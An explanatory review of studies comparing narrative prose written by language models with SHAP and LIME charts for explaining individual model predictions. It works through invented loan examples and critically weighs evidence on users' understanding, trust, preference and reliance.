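# Narrative prose versus charts for explaining model predictions: effects on user understanding and reliance

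## One prediction shown as a table, a chart and a story

Banks, employers and schools use statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, an employee will leave or a student will fail mathematics. The most accurate models are often too complicated for people to follow. A random forest, for instance, combines the results of hundreds of decision trees. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make such predictions understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" when a decision about them is based on a high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring.

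For data in rows and columns, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature raised or lowered one prediction. Software usually draws this list as a chart. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to turn it into a narrative explanation, a short prose passage about why the prediction came out as it did. Users tend to prefer the prose, but it is harder to test whether they also understand the model better or judge more wisely when to follow it.

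### What the numbers mean

The most widely used attribution method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed it so that the numbers add up to the prediction:

prediction = base value + sum of contributions

or, in symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the model's output for one case x, M is the number of features and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. The base value φ₀ is the prediction for a case about which nothing is known. In practice it is the model's average prediction over some set of reference data.

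In this invented example, a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, and its average estimate is 0.30. One applicant's account is overdrawn, which adds 0.20. The applicant is also unemployed, which adds 0.12, but has a good credit history, which subtracts 0.05. The prediction is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.57.

The contributions are based on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The applicant's features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's contribution is the average amount by which revealing it moves the estimate. The averaging matters because that amount can depend on which features came before. If the overdraft moves the estimate by 0.18 when it comes before the unemployment and by 0.22 when it comes after, its contribution is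 the mean, 0.20. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit in which the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls because the model has changed to give it more weight.

Each contribution depends on the reference data. The same overdraft would count for much less if nearly all the applicants in that data were overdrawn. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on such choices, and they warn against confusing contributions with causal effects. The +0.12 for unemployment describes a shift in the model's output relative to its average. It is not evidence that finding a job would make this person 12 percentage points less likely to default. Readers may draw that causal conclusion from a chart themselves, whereas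 the wording of a story can easily state it outright.

### The same applicant in three formats

As a table, with a running total added, the invented prediction looks like this:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | | 0.30 |
| Checking account | overdrawn | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Employment | unemployed | +0.12 | 0.62 |
| Credit history | good | −0.05 | 0.57 |

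A bar chart of the same numbers has one horizontal bar per feature, starting at a zero line, with the longest bar at the top. The bars for the account and unemployment extend right to +0.20 and +0.12, and the bar for credit history extends left to −0.05. A waterfall plot is a variant in which each bar starts where the adjacent bar ended, so the bars form a staircase from 0.30 to 0.57. The waterfall function in the SHAP software library shows ten rows by default and combines the smallest features at the bottom.

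A force plot shows the features' effects along a single scale of predicted probability, with a mark at the base value. Red features push the prediction higher and blue ones push it lower, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language. For the invented applicant, the red segments run from the left up to 0.57, with unemployment covering 0.25 to 0.37 and the overdraft covering 0.37 to 0.57. The blue segment for credit history is on the other side, between 0.57 and 0.62. Red exceeds blue by 0.27, which is the distance from the base value to the prediction, but a newcomer may wonder why the red begins at 0.25 when the base value is 0.30. By default, the SHAP library labels only features that make up more than 5% of the total push in both directions. That total is 0.37 here, so the cut-off is about 0.02 and all three features are labelled.

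And here is a narrative explanation, also invented, in four sentences:

> The model rates this applicant as likely to default on the loan. The main reason is the overdrawn account, which suggests that the applicant already struggles to cover everyday costs. The applicant's unemployment also contributed to the prediction, because it leaves no steady income for repayments.

The story gives reasons involving everyday costs and a steady income, which are not in the table and come from general knowledge about money. The model may link overdrafts to default simply because many overdrawn customers in its training data defaulted. The story also adds connectives ("on top of that", "therefore", "taken together"), which make a list read like an argument, and a closing sentence that summarizes the argument.

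The story leaves out all the numbers. A reader can still tell that the account mattered most, but not by how much, or how far this applicant's risk is above the average. The story also omits the credit history because it made the smallest contribution, even though it was the only factor in the applicant's favour.

Direct text gives the same facts in sentences, without a story: "The model estimates a 57% risk of default, against an average of 30%. The overdrawn account added 20 percentage points and unemployment added 12, while a good credit history took off 5." Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call such text a description and regard it as inferior to a narrative, which they say needs a continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and a varied vocabulary.

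Their own example shows how a continuous narrative can misrepresent an attribution. It starts from a SHAP attribution for a credit applicant, with a loan of 3,632 euros at +0.13 (towards bad risk), an age of 22 at −0.12 and three smaller features. The description lists the five numbers in near-identical sentences. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back, and the remaining features build on that shift until a good rating results. No such sequence took place, since SHAP averages over every order of the features.

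Cedro and Martens also measured how much each text depends on its sentence order. They shuffled the sentences and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity rose by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the description. This gap is modest and comes from a single pair of texts.

### How a language model comes to write the story

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Dams and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, the method behind much of this research, using GPT-4. The prompt for SHAP first describes the dataset, its features and the outcome to predict. It then gives the model's prediction for one case, a short explanation of Shapley values as a fair division of a payout among players, and a table of every feature with its value and SHAP value for that case. The instructions at the end require GPT-4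 to write a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have predicted this outcome. The story must focus on the features with the highest absolute SHAP values, end with a short summary and be no longer than eight sentences.

These instructions determine much of what the reader sees, and they deliberately leave out features with small SHAP values. The researchers included the summary and the length limit partly because research on science communication suggests that they make a narrative more persuasive, which is a different aim from making it more informative. They also asked for "potential interactions that fit the story", but a SHAP table of this kind has only one number per feature and no interactions, so GPT-4 has to supply them from elsewhere. The prompt also includes the actual outcome and whether the prediction was correct. This matters for applying the results to a working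 system, because a bank deciding on a loan would not yet have either piece of information.

One of the resulting stories concerns a Portuguese pupil whom the model gave a 44% chance of passing mathematics. It opens, "The student in question has been going through a challenging time." The data include a poor health rating, 22 absences and two earlier failures. The story also suggests that a romantic relationship might be distracting the pupil from schoolwork, but this is a guess, because the table records only whether the pupil is in a relationship. In a later version of the paper, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) printed a story about a loan applicant described by twenty features. It correctly identifies the overdrawn account but describes the applicant as living in their own house, although the table lists "rent".

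Other prompts produce different prose. For *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o only the largest contributions, each as a feature name, a value and a SHAP number, and asked for a readable version. Users set the style by writing three to five sample narratives. In the house-price example, 2,090 square feet of living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor adds about $16,200. The text keeps the size of each contribution and doesn't speculate about why buyers like space. The researchers call this a narrative, but it is closer to direct text, so anyone judging a study should read a sample of its prose rather than rely on the label.

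Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior author, argued in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that prose frees researchers from choosing which features to display, which is difficult when a bar chart would need more than a hundred bars. But the *Explingo* prompt includes only the top few features, so the selection still happens before the prose is written.

Some of the language model's work is translating feature names into ordinary language. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags money mules, people who move stolen funds through their accounts. Its charts had rows such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" with a SHAP value of +0.34. The language model rewrote this as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", which left out the SHAP value but let an analyst tell what the feature was.

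Van den Bulck and colleagues used a newer prompt with five parts: the dataset, an explanation of SHAP, the applicant's profile, the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and the writing task. The profile includes averages for accepted applicants, so a rejected applicant could read in one story that 48 months was a far longer repayment period than the 18 or so typical of approved loans. The comparison is useful and accurate, but the SHAP values do not contain it. If a reader learns more from this story than from a force plot, the extra averages may be the reason.

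### What a study can measure

Which format works better depends on what researchers measure. The table lists the main outcomes, using the invented applicant as the example. A seeded error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into the prediction, the attribution or the prose.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The format users choose or rate higher | "Would you rather have the chart or the story?" |
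| Perceived understanding | Users' rating of how well they understand | "I understand why the estimate is 0.57" (1 to 5) |
| Comprehension | Answers to questions that have a correct answer | "Which feature lowered the estimate?" |
| Trust | Users' rating of how far they believe in the model | "I would let this model screen applicants" (1 to 5) |
| Confidence | How sure users are of their own answer or decision | "How certain are you that refusal is right?" |
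| Reliance | How often users follow the prediction | The user refuses the loan |
| Error detection | How often users notice a seeded error | The story blames a *bad* credit history; the user objects |

Users can rely on a model too much. If this applicant would have repaid the loan, a user who refuses it because of the model's prediction shows overreliance, which means following a wrong prediction. Appropriate reliance means following the model's correct predictions and rejecting its incorrect ones, so a study can measure it only if it includes both.

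Studies use different names for outcomes, so the wording of the question is a safer guide. For instance, the "confidence" item in the XAIstories surveys measures whether people feel more confident in their *understanding* of the prediction, which is perceived understanding by the definitions above.

Martens and colleagues showed 68 lay people both SHAP plots and stories that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values. Participants gave more correct answers about the model with the stories, a pattern that *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also identifies. But their own credit decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time with either format. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

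Many studies report such differences as odds ratios with confidence intervals. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 60% of story readers and 50% of chart readers answer correctly, the odds are 1.5 (60/40) and 1 (50/50), so the odds ratio is 1.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. If the interval around an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the formats.

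## Setting up a fair comparison of prose and chart

A story usually differs from a chart in several ways at once. If story readers answer more questions correctly than chart readers, any of these differences could be the cause, and it may not be the use of prose, even if the interval around the odds ratio excludes 1.

### What changes when a story replaces a chart

Replacing a chart with a story changes the medium and usually the choice of features too. Chart readers compare lengths and colours, while story readers depend on phrases such as "the main reason". Martens and colleagues used datasets with around 25 to 40 features, and their stories covered only the most important ones. For one comprehension question, people had to pick the one-sentence summary that best described why an applicant got a good or poor assessment. Story readers had just read the story's closing summary, while chart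 readers had to put one together themselves. A shorter chart with a one-line caption might have narrowed the gap, but the survey did not include one.

Narratives also add causal claims, which Cedro and Martens require of them. Their credit narrative contains "as a result" and "therefore", which the matching description lacks. *How good is my story?* (2024), which proposes ways to score such narratives, treats the assumptions a language model adds separately from faithfulness to the attribution. Perplexity worked for identifying unreasonable assumptions in an idealized test, but it gave inconsistent results on assumptions that language models had actually generated. Researchers who want to keep such claims out of a comparison will probably have to read the texts themselves.

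Length is easier to check. Cedro and Martens' narrative has 117 words and their description has 77, so the narrative is about 50% longer, though both cover the same five features.

Finally, people may rate a chart higher just because a paragraph sits beside it, whatever the paragraph contains. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a small survey on liver disease predictions that allowed for this. It compared a SHAP plot alone, the plot with a generic ChatGPT explanation, and the plot with an explanation written from a fuller prompt, which included plain feature names and medical background. Both explanations add text, so any difference between their ratings must come from wording or content. But the survey measured only perceived understanding, and even the generic explanation was about the plot. A stricter control is a placebo narrative, which reads fluently but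 carries no information about the case.

### Which comparison isolates which change

Each row of this table pairs two things that researchers could show to readers.

| Comparison | What differs | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only and chart | Whether there is an explanation | Whether the chart has any effect |
| Chart and direct text, same facts | Medium | The effect of words in place of shapes |
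| Direct text and story, same facts and length | Narrative form | The effect of telling the facts as a story |
| Chart and story | Medium, features, causal claims, length and form | Which package does better, but not why |
| Chart and chart plus text | The added text, with everything in it | Whether adding this particular text helps |
| Chart plus placebo text and chart plus informative text | Information about the case | Whether the content matters |

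A fair comparison needs a prediction-only condition, though it is easy to forget. Without it, a tie between chart and narrative could mean that both help or that neither does. An earlier study by Dwiyanti and colleagues included this condition. The prediction alone got the lowest ratings for understandability, and a chart with a ChatGPT summary got the highest.

Evidence for replacing a chart with prose does not necessarily support adding prose to the chart, or vice versa. A bank that replaces its force plot with prose may lose the numbers, while one that adds prose keeps them but gives its staff more to read.

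*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP plots of house-price predictions with stories that a language model wrote from SHAP values. About three quarters of respondents rated the stories easier to understand (76.4% for one kind of story and 74.3% for the other). But the stories also answered "what if" and "why not" questions and followed a set plot structure (and, but, therefore). A standard SHAP plot has neither, so the ratings reflect the combined effect of the prose, the questions and the plot structure.

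In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, once alone and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. One was a SHAP chart for a single patient, and the others included heatmaps and charts of a model's overall behaviour. With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26, both on five-point scales.

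The chart stayed the same in this experiment, so the added text must be responsible for the effect, but that text did much more than narrate the chart. The prompt required the text to state the model's purpose, explain how to read the chart, interpret the case, offer an analogy, give a practical implication and report any available accuracy improvements. For example, the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure alone could increase trust, and it could have gone in a caption. Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension, and they accept that their results fit either real understanding or an illusion of it.

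The order of chart and text also matters. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026), a study of ordinary data charts, some people read a text before they saw the chart. All 120 of their first descriptions summarized the text's claims, and they then used the chart mainly to confirm what they had read. If an attribution story has the same effect, a reader who gets it first may not examine the chart independently. A study can also test the effect of adding a chart to text. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports higher ratings for text with a plot than for text alone on all eight of its quality dimensions, but the raters in that comparison were LLM judges.

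Researchers can match the content of a text and a diagram much more closely by producing both from the same source. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 lay out its reasoning on a puzzle as a map of arguments, then produced a text and an interactive graph from that map. The 204 participants saw one or the other. The graph reduced overreliance by 14 percentage points on verbal logic puzzles, but it reduced appropriate reliance by 16.5 points on visual pattern puzzles. Participants were more satisfied with the text on the logic puzzles and with the graph on the pattern puzzles, although those formats served them worse.

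This reversal suggests that one format may not be best for every task, although the material was a language model's own reasoning and not an attribution. Even here, the two formats were not perfectly matched, because the graph showed shortened statements by default and participants had to hover over a node to read its full wording.

### The same cancer risks as charts and as text

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of format and content in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used a real attribution for QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk from their characteristics and symptoms. In an earlier study, a chart of feature weights did not increase general practitioners' trust in the tool, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand.

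The new participants read about fictional patients. One was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated this patient's risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The explanations compared each patient with a healthy baseline patient of the same sex, a 40-year-old non-smoker with no symptoms.

Besides SHAP, the researchers used a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1. It changes one feature to its baseline value, leaves all the others alone and records how far the prediction moves:

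contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

For the patient above, difficulty swallowing contributes 30.8 percentage points, so without that symptom her estimated risk would be 31.9 − 30.8 = 1.1%. In the SHAP terms used earlier, this is the feature's contribution when it comes last in the order. Unlike SHAP contributions, Occlusion-1 contributions need not add up to the gap between the baseline and the prediction. The six that participants saw for this patient total about 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk. This happens because the risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of several takes away most of the risk.

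The three explanations were a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart and an Occlusion-1 text. Each showed the six features with the largest contributions. The text was a bulleted list with items such as "age of 65 increased this risk by 28.743% (relative to age of 40)". This is direct text, not written by a language model. All three explanations came with a short note on how to read the percentages, so nobody saw a chart without text.

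A complete design would also have included a SHAP text, but the researchers chose not to write one. They argued that SHAP has no intuitive reading like that of Occlusion-1, that most users would not understand the game theory behind it, and that a simplified version might misrepresent the method and make the test unfair. SHAP stories written by language models do make such simplifications. Without a SHAP text, the SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text differ in both method and format, so only the comparison between the Occlusion-1 chart and text isolates the effect of format.

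Rago and colleagues ran the experiment on 94 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students at UK universities. Everyone saw the SHAP chart for one low-risk and one high-risk patient. For two further patients, half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 chart and the other half saw the text. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they would trust it. The table gives the estimated differences in points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number favours the second explanation named.

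| Comparison | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Occlusion-1 (both formats) | 0.45 (0.16 to 0.73) | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.70) | 0.38 (0.02 to 0.75) |
| SHAP chart and Occlusion-1 chart | 0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | 0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | 0.39 (−0.03 to 0.80) | 0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) |
| SHAP chart and Occlusion-1 text | 0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | 0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) | 0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) | 0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |
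| Occlusion-1 chart and Occlusion-1 text | 1.06 (0.19 to 1.94) | −0.09 (−0.97 to 0.79) | 0.36 (−0.50 to 1.22) | 0.37 (−0.48 to 1.21) |

The bottom row is the one that matters for format. Members of the public rated their understanding about one point higher with the list than with a chart of the same numbers. Medical students showed no such difference, and neither group clearly trusted one format more. (The students' last coefficient may have the wrong sign, since their average trust was 6.03 for the chart and 5.66 for the text, but the interval includes zero either way.)

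The bottom row is also the least precise, because it compares different people, while the other rows compare ratings by the same person. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a gap of 1.15 points between the public and the students, with a range from about −0.1 to 2.4. The text may therefore help the public more than medical students, who had already heard more about medical algorithms, but the experiment does not establish this.

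Rago and colleagues conclude that format, rather than content, is often the critical factor. They note that the Occlusion-1 text beat the SHAP chart on perceived understanding in both samples, while the Occlusion-1 chart did not. This evidence is persuasive for the public but weak for the students, because the students' two estimates, 0.67 and 0.51, are close together and differ mainly in that only one is statistically significant. The students' trust ratings even point towards the chart.

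The experiment also tested comprehension by asking participants, on a new page, to choose which of four descriptions best explained what the percentages meant. Someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right, or odds of 0.33. For SHAP, the odds of a correct answer were 0.46 (0.24 to 0.76) among the public and 0.32 (0.12 to 0.87) among the students. For Occlusion-1, they were 0.31 (0.10 to 0.60) among the public and 0.64 (0.38 to 1.08) among the students. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1, roughly 39% correct, was clearly better than guessing.

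Those results are poor for explanations that had average ratings for understanding of 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10, especially since the note above every Occlusion-1 explanation had given the correct answer in almost the same words. When asked the simpler question of which feature was most important for each of four patients, 72% of the public and 86% of the students were right at least three times. The researchers suggest that the question about definitions may have been too hard. They also pooled the answers for the chart and the text on that question, so the results don't show whether the text improved comprehension.

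### The same facts as direct text and as a story

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) kept the medium the same and varied the narrative form. In Study 1, 240 adults taking an online survey in Chinese saw the same numbers and the same two causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. One graph was about private tutoring and test scores, and the other was about interest rates, inflation and unemployment. Half of the participants also read direct text about each graph, and the other half read a story.

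The direct text and the story in each pair came from the same list of checked facts, including the direction of every relationship and the values before and after a change, such as an increase in tutoring from 5.23 to 10 hours a week. The direct text described the variables and their relationships. The story added a fictional character, a goal and a sequence of events. The texts in each pair differed in length by less than 10%. For example, the opening text about tutoring had 403 characters in the direct version and 423 in the story.

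Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions with known correct answers, two for each of three reasoning problems. The first problem was confounding, where a common cause distorts the link between two variables. The second was selection, where looking only at some cases, such as the highest scorers, creates a misleading association. The third was total-effect adjustment, which means deciding what to hold constant when measuring the whole effect of something. For example, tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much pupils study on their own, so an analyst who holds self-study constant leaves out part of the effect.

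Story readers answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for readers of direct text. In the primary analysis, the odds ratio was 1.55 in favour of the story, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, which is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. A secondary analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48, which just excludes 1 (no difference).

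The primary analysis is a mixed-effects model, which assigns each participant a level of ability and estimates how the story would change the odds of a correct answer for a person at a given level. The secondary analysis uses generalized estimating equations, which compare the average odds in the two groups while allowing for correlation among each person's six answers. The questions were very easy, and 76.7% of participants got all six right. It is hard to judge from a perfect score how able a person is, or how much a different text would have helped, so the estimate for an individual is very uncertain, while the group average is easier to estimate.

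There are good reasons not to rely on the significant result. Deng and colleagues had designated the mixed-effects model as their confirmatory test, and their appendix describes the other model as a check on it, not a replacement. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.48, which is closer to the primary estimate than to the secondary one. Average total scores, 5.49 and 5.28 out of 6, also did not differ significantly (p = .211). The study suggests a small benefit at most and does not establish one.

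The story seemed to help most with total-effect adjustment. In the secondary analysis, accuracy on those two questions was 9.08 percentage points higher for story readers (3.06 to 15.10). The primary model's estimate was in the same direction but again inconclusive. Deng and colleagues think a sequence of events may help readers keep track of the steps between a cause and its outcome. This is plausible, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis of two questions and needs to be replicated with more.

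Story readers also reported a stronger sense of being in the situation (5.77 versus 5.22 on a seven-point scale). They trusted the model slightly less, though the difference was not significant, and reported about the same effort.

Even with this matching, the texts differed in more than their plot. The direct text used terms such as "control" and "common cause", which could help or hinder readers answering questions on those topics, and the story used the order of events as a cue. Deng and colleagues therefore say that they compared two complete texts, not narrative form in isolation.

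The result is even harder to apply to feature attributions. A causal graph shows what causes what, so a story about it can use causal language and remain accurate. SHAP contributions are not causal effects, so an accurate story about them could not always include the chain of events from cause to outcome that may have helped Deng and colleagues' readers.

### Combining the evidence

These results don't establish that a story works better than a chart, even if the public finds text clearer than a chart and a story is perhaps a little better than direct text. Rago and colleagues' format comparison measured how well people thought they understood, while Deng and colleagues counted correct answers. The text in the cancer experiment was a list of percentages, which many stories leave out. Everyone in the causal-graph experiment had a diagram, so we can't infer from it how a story performs without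 one.

A direct test would present one set of SHAP values as a chart, as direct text and as a story, with the same features and numbers in each. It would include a prediction-only group as a baseline and use questions whose answers are not given in the story's closing sentence. Testing the effect of adding prose to a chart would also require pairing the chart with direct text, with the story and with a placebo narrative of the same length.

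A bank choosing between two finished screens can run a simpler comparison. If it tests staff on realistic cases using the actual chart and the actual narrative, it will learn which screen works better for them. It will not learn which difference between the screens caused the result, so it should repeat the test when it changes the prompt, the language model or the number of features on the chart.

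## Asking users what they prefer and trust

The easiest way for a bank to compare two explanation screens is to show its staff both and ask which they like. When researchers do this, people usually choose prose, but the margin depends on the exact question and on what else they can see when they answer.

### Choosing between a story and a bar graph

In a pilot study reported in *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) asked 20 people from Prolific, an online research panel, whether they preferred narratives or bar graphs. Each person saw six predictions about house prices or school results, each explained both in prose and as a bar graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the candidate texts from the three largest SHAP contributions. At the end, twelve people preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the graphs and four had no preference.

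That is a three-to-one lead among only 16 people. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Zytek and colleagues mention six questions but report average ratings for five:

| Statement, in short | Narrative | Bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| I understand the algorithm's workings | 4.44 | 4.07 |
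| Useful | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Helps me judge when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Clear | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Detailed enough | 4.17 | 2.99 |

Prose scored higher on every item, with its smallest lead on understanding how the algorithm works (0.37 points) and its largest on detail (1.18 points). The large lead on detail is surprising, because a graph has plenty of room for three contributions. The prompts also gave the language model each feature's average value, and one prompt asked for comparisons with these averages, so the prose may have contained more information than the graph.

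The study also used only the best-rated narratives, which favoured the format. The researchers had generated 180 and scored them for qualities such as accuracy and fluency. On their accuracy scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4's texts averaged 1.79 and GPT-3.5's averaged 1.21. A bank's system would have to show whatever the language model wrote for each applicant, including the weaker texts.

*GnnXemplar* (2025) describes a larger survey in which the content differed less between formats. It tested explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as people linked by friendships. Sixty people each answered five questions by choosing between a text and a diagram of part of the network, both giving the same explanation. They chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and the preference was statistically significant for four of the five questions. However,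 the diagrams showed dense networks, which are probably harder to read than a bar chart with a few rows.

### What the 93% figure measures

Martens and colleagues found a much higher figure in the second of their four surveys on stories written by GPT-4. They recruited 66 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw two predictions, each with a list of the case's features and a story based on SHAP values. When asked, "Do you think this story provides a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction?", participants answered yes in 93.2% of cases.

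Participants saw no chart, so this percentage cannot show whether they would have found prose more convincing than a chart such as a force plot. The answer options also favoured a yes, because only people who answered no had to explain themselves, which took paid workers longer.

Martens and colleagues write that lay people found the stories "more convincing" in 93.2% of cases, but readers could misread this because they don't say what the stories were compared with. *How good is my story?* cites their evidence that users find such narratives accessible, then describes Zytek and colleagues' finding that users preferred narratives to plots as "similar results", although the two findings are different.

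Survey 1 suggests that explanations can convince people fairly easily. In it, 82 lay people looked at photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. They wrote their own two-line explanation of each mistake and compared it with one by GPT-4. GPT-4 based its explanation on a counterfactual, a change to the input that would alter the prediction. For example, blurring the cloud in the lighthouse picture changed the label. In 75.4% of answers, participants found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own.

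The researchers also tested explanations that GPT-4 had written without the counterfactual, so it had to guess why the classifier went wrong. These still seemed at least as convincing in 66.8% of answers. Evidence about how the classifier behaved therefore raised this share by less than nine percentage points. The shares with and without the counterfactual both count ties as successes, so the researchers' 50% benchmark is too easy to beat.

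In survey 3, 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network answered the same question as in survey 2, and could also see the force plot and the SHAP values. They found the story convincing in 77.8% of cases and a valuable addition to the plot in 81.4%. The table shows how many people in surveys 2 and 3 agreed with four other statements about the stories. Its last column shows how many of the 68 lay people in survey 4, who had used both formats, preferred stories to SHAP plots on the same points.

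| Statement | Lay people, no chart (survey 2) | Data scientists, own use (survey 3) | Data scientists, for the public (survey 3) | Lay people, story over chart (survey 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% | 79.0% |
| More confident in understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% | 72.1% |
| Would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% | 85.3% |

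Only 14 of the 36 data scientists (38.9%) felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories, but 33 (91.7%) expected the stories to have that effect on the public. A smaller share of lay people, just under 80%, answered positively about themselves.

The data scientists' comments help explain their reservations. Six saw little added value because the story mostly repeated the plot and the table, which they found more intuitive and efficient. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one of them described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". The second complaint is more serious for a bank, since a customer who sees only the story cannot tell which parts come from the attribution. Lay people criticized the stories instead for covering too few features.

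Other data scientists were more positive. Eighteen pointed to uses with non-specialists, such as business communication, and one said that checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch.

The best figure for stories against charts comes from survey 4, where the preference for stories ranged from 72% to 85%. Most people thought stories helped them understand faster, but on average they took 10.6% longer to answer questions with a story than with a plot. They also answered more of the comprehension questions correctly with stories, so the extra time may have been worthwhile.

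### Seeing one format or both

People may judge a format differently when an alternative is beside it. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 56 people in *Mind the XAI Gap*. Their model used fitness-tracker data to classify well-being as positive or negative. The chart came from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. First, 25 people rated the chart alone and 31 rated a text alone. Then all 56 saw the chart and text together and rated both.

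The scores below average four ratings (supportive, easy, efficient and clear) on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Situation | LIME chart | Text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one format | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Everyone saw both | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The gap between the chart's and the text's scores was four times as large when people could compare the two. When separate groups saw them, the gap was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation puts its 95% interval between about −0.5 and 1.1. The small groups account for some of this uncertainty. But the average scores also changed. The chart scored lower and the text higher with separate groups, as one would expect if people exaggerate a difference once they notice it.

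Testing each explanation on a separate group is more realistic for a loan applicant who receives a single explanation. A side-by-side rating is more relevant to a manager choosing between two products, though it mainly predicts which one the manager will buy.

In this study, the language model LLaMA 3 saw some worked examples of LIME output and then made its own estimate of each feature's importance in the new case, so its text was not a description of the chart. Its rankings agreed closely with LIME's in a check on 20 cases (a correlation of 0.92), but the text and the chart could still differ in content. Most of the participants (39 of 56) came from science and engineering, so they were not very typical of bank customers.

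Preference rates also depend on how many options of each kind participants see. In *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024), 114 students imagined that they were taking three online courses and that a model had predicted whether they would pass. They preferred explanations by a language model 89.52% of the time, but three of the four explanations in each choice came from the language model, so random choice would have picked one of these 75% of the time. The preference is still strong, since each of the three won about 30% of the choices on average and the standard explanation won about 10%.

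All four explanations combined text with a graph, however, so the students' preference was not for prose over charts. The standard text listed the important features in a fixed template, with definitions such as "the standard deviation of the time between sessions". The language model's versions addressed the student directly, described strengths and weaknesses, and recommended what to study in the coming weeks. Students may well have preferred these versions for their advice, which a feature attribution does not contain.

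### Adding text to a chart

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) compared a chart, a narrative and the two together in a study of 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. The explanations covered predictions from graph neural networks, such as whether a basketball player earned a high salary. The chart showed the most influential features and connections, and GPT-4o turned the same output into a narrative, adding general knowledge about basketball.

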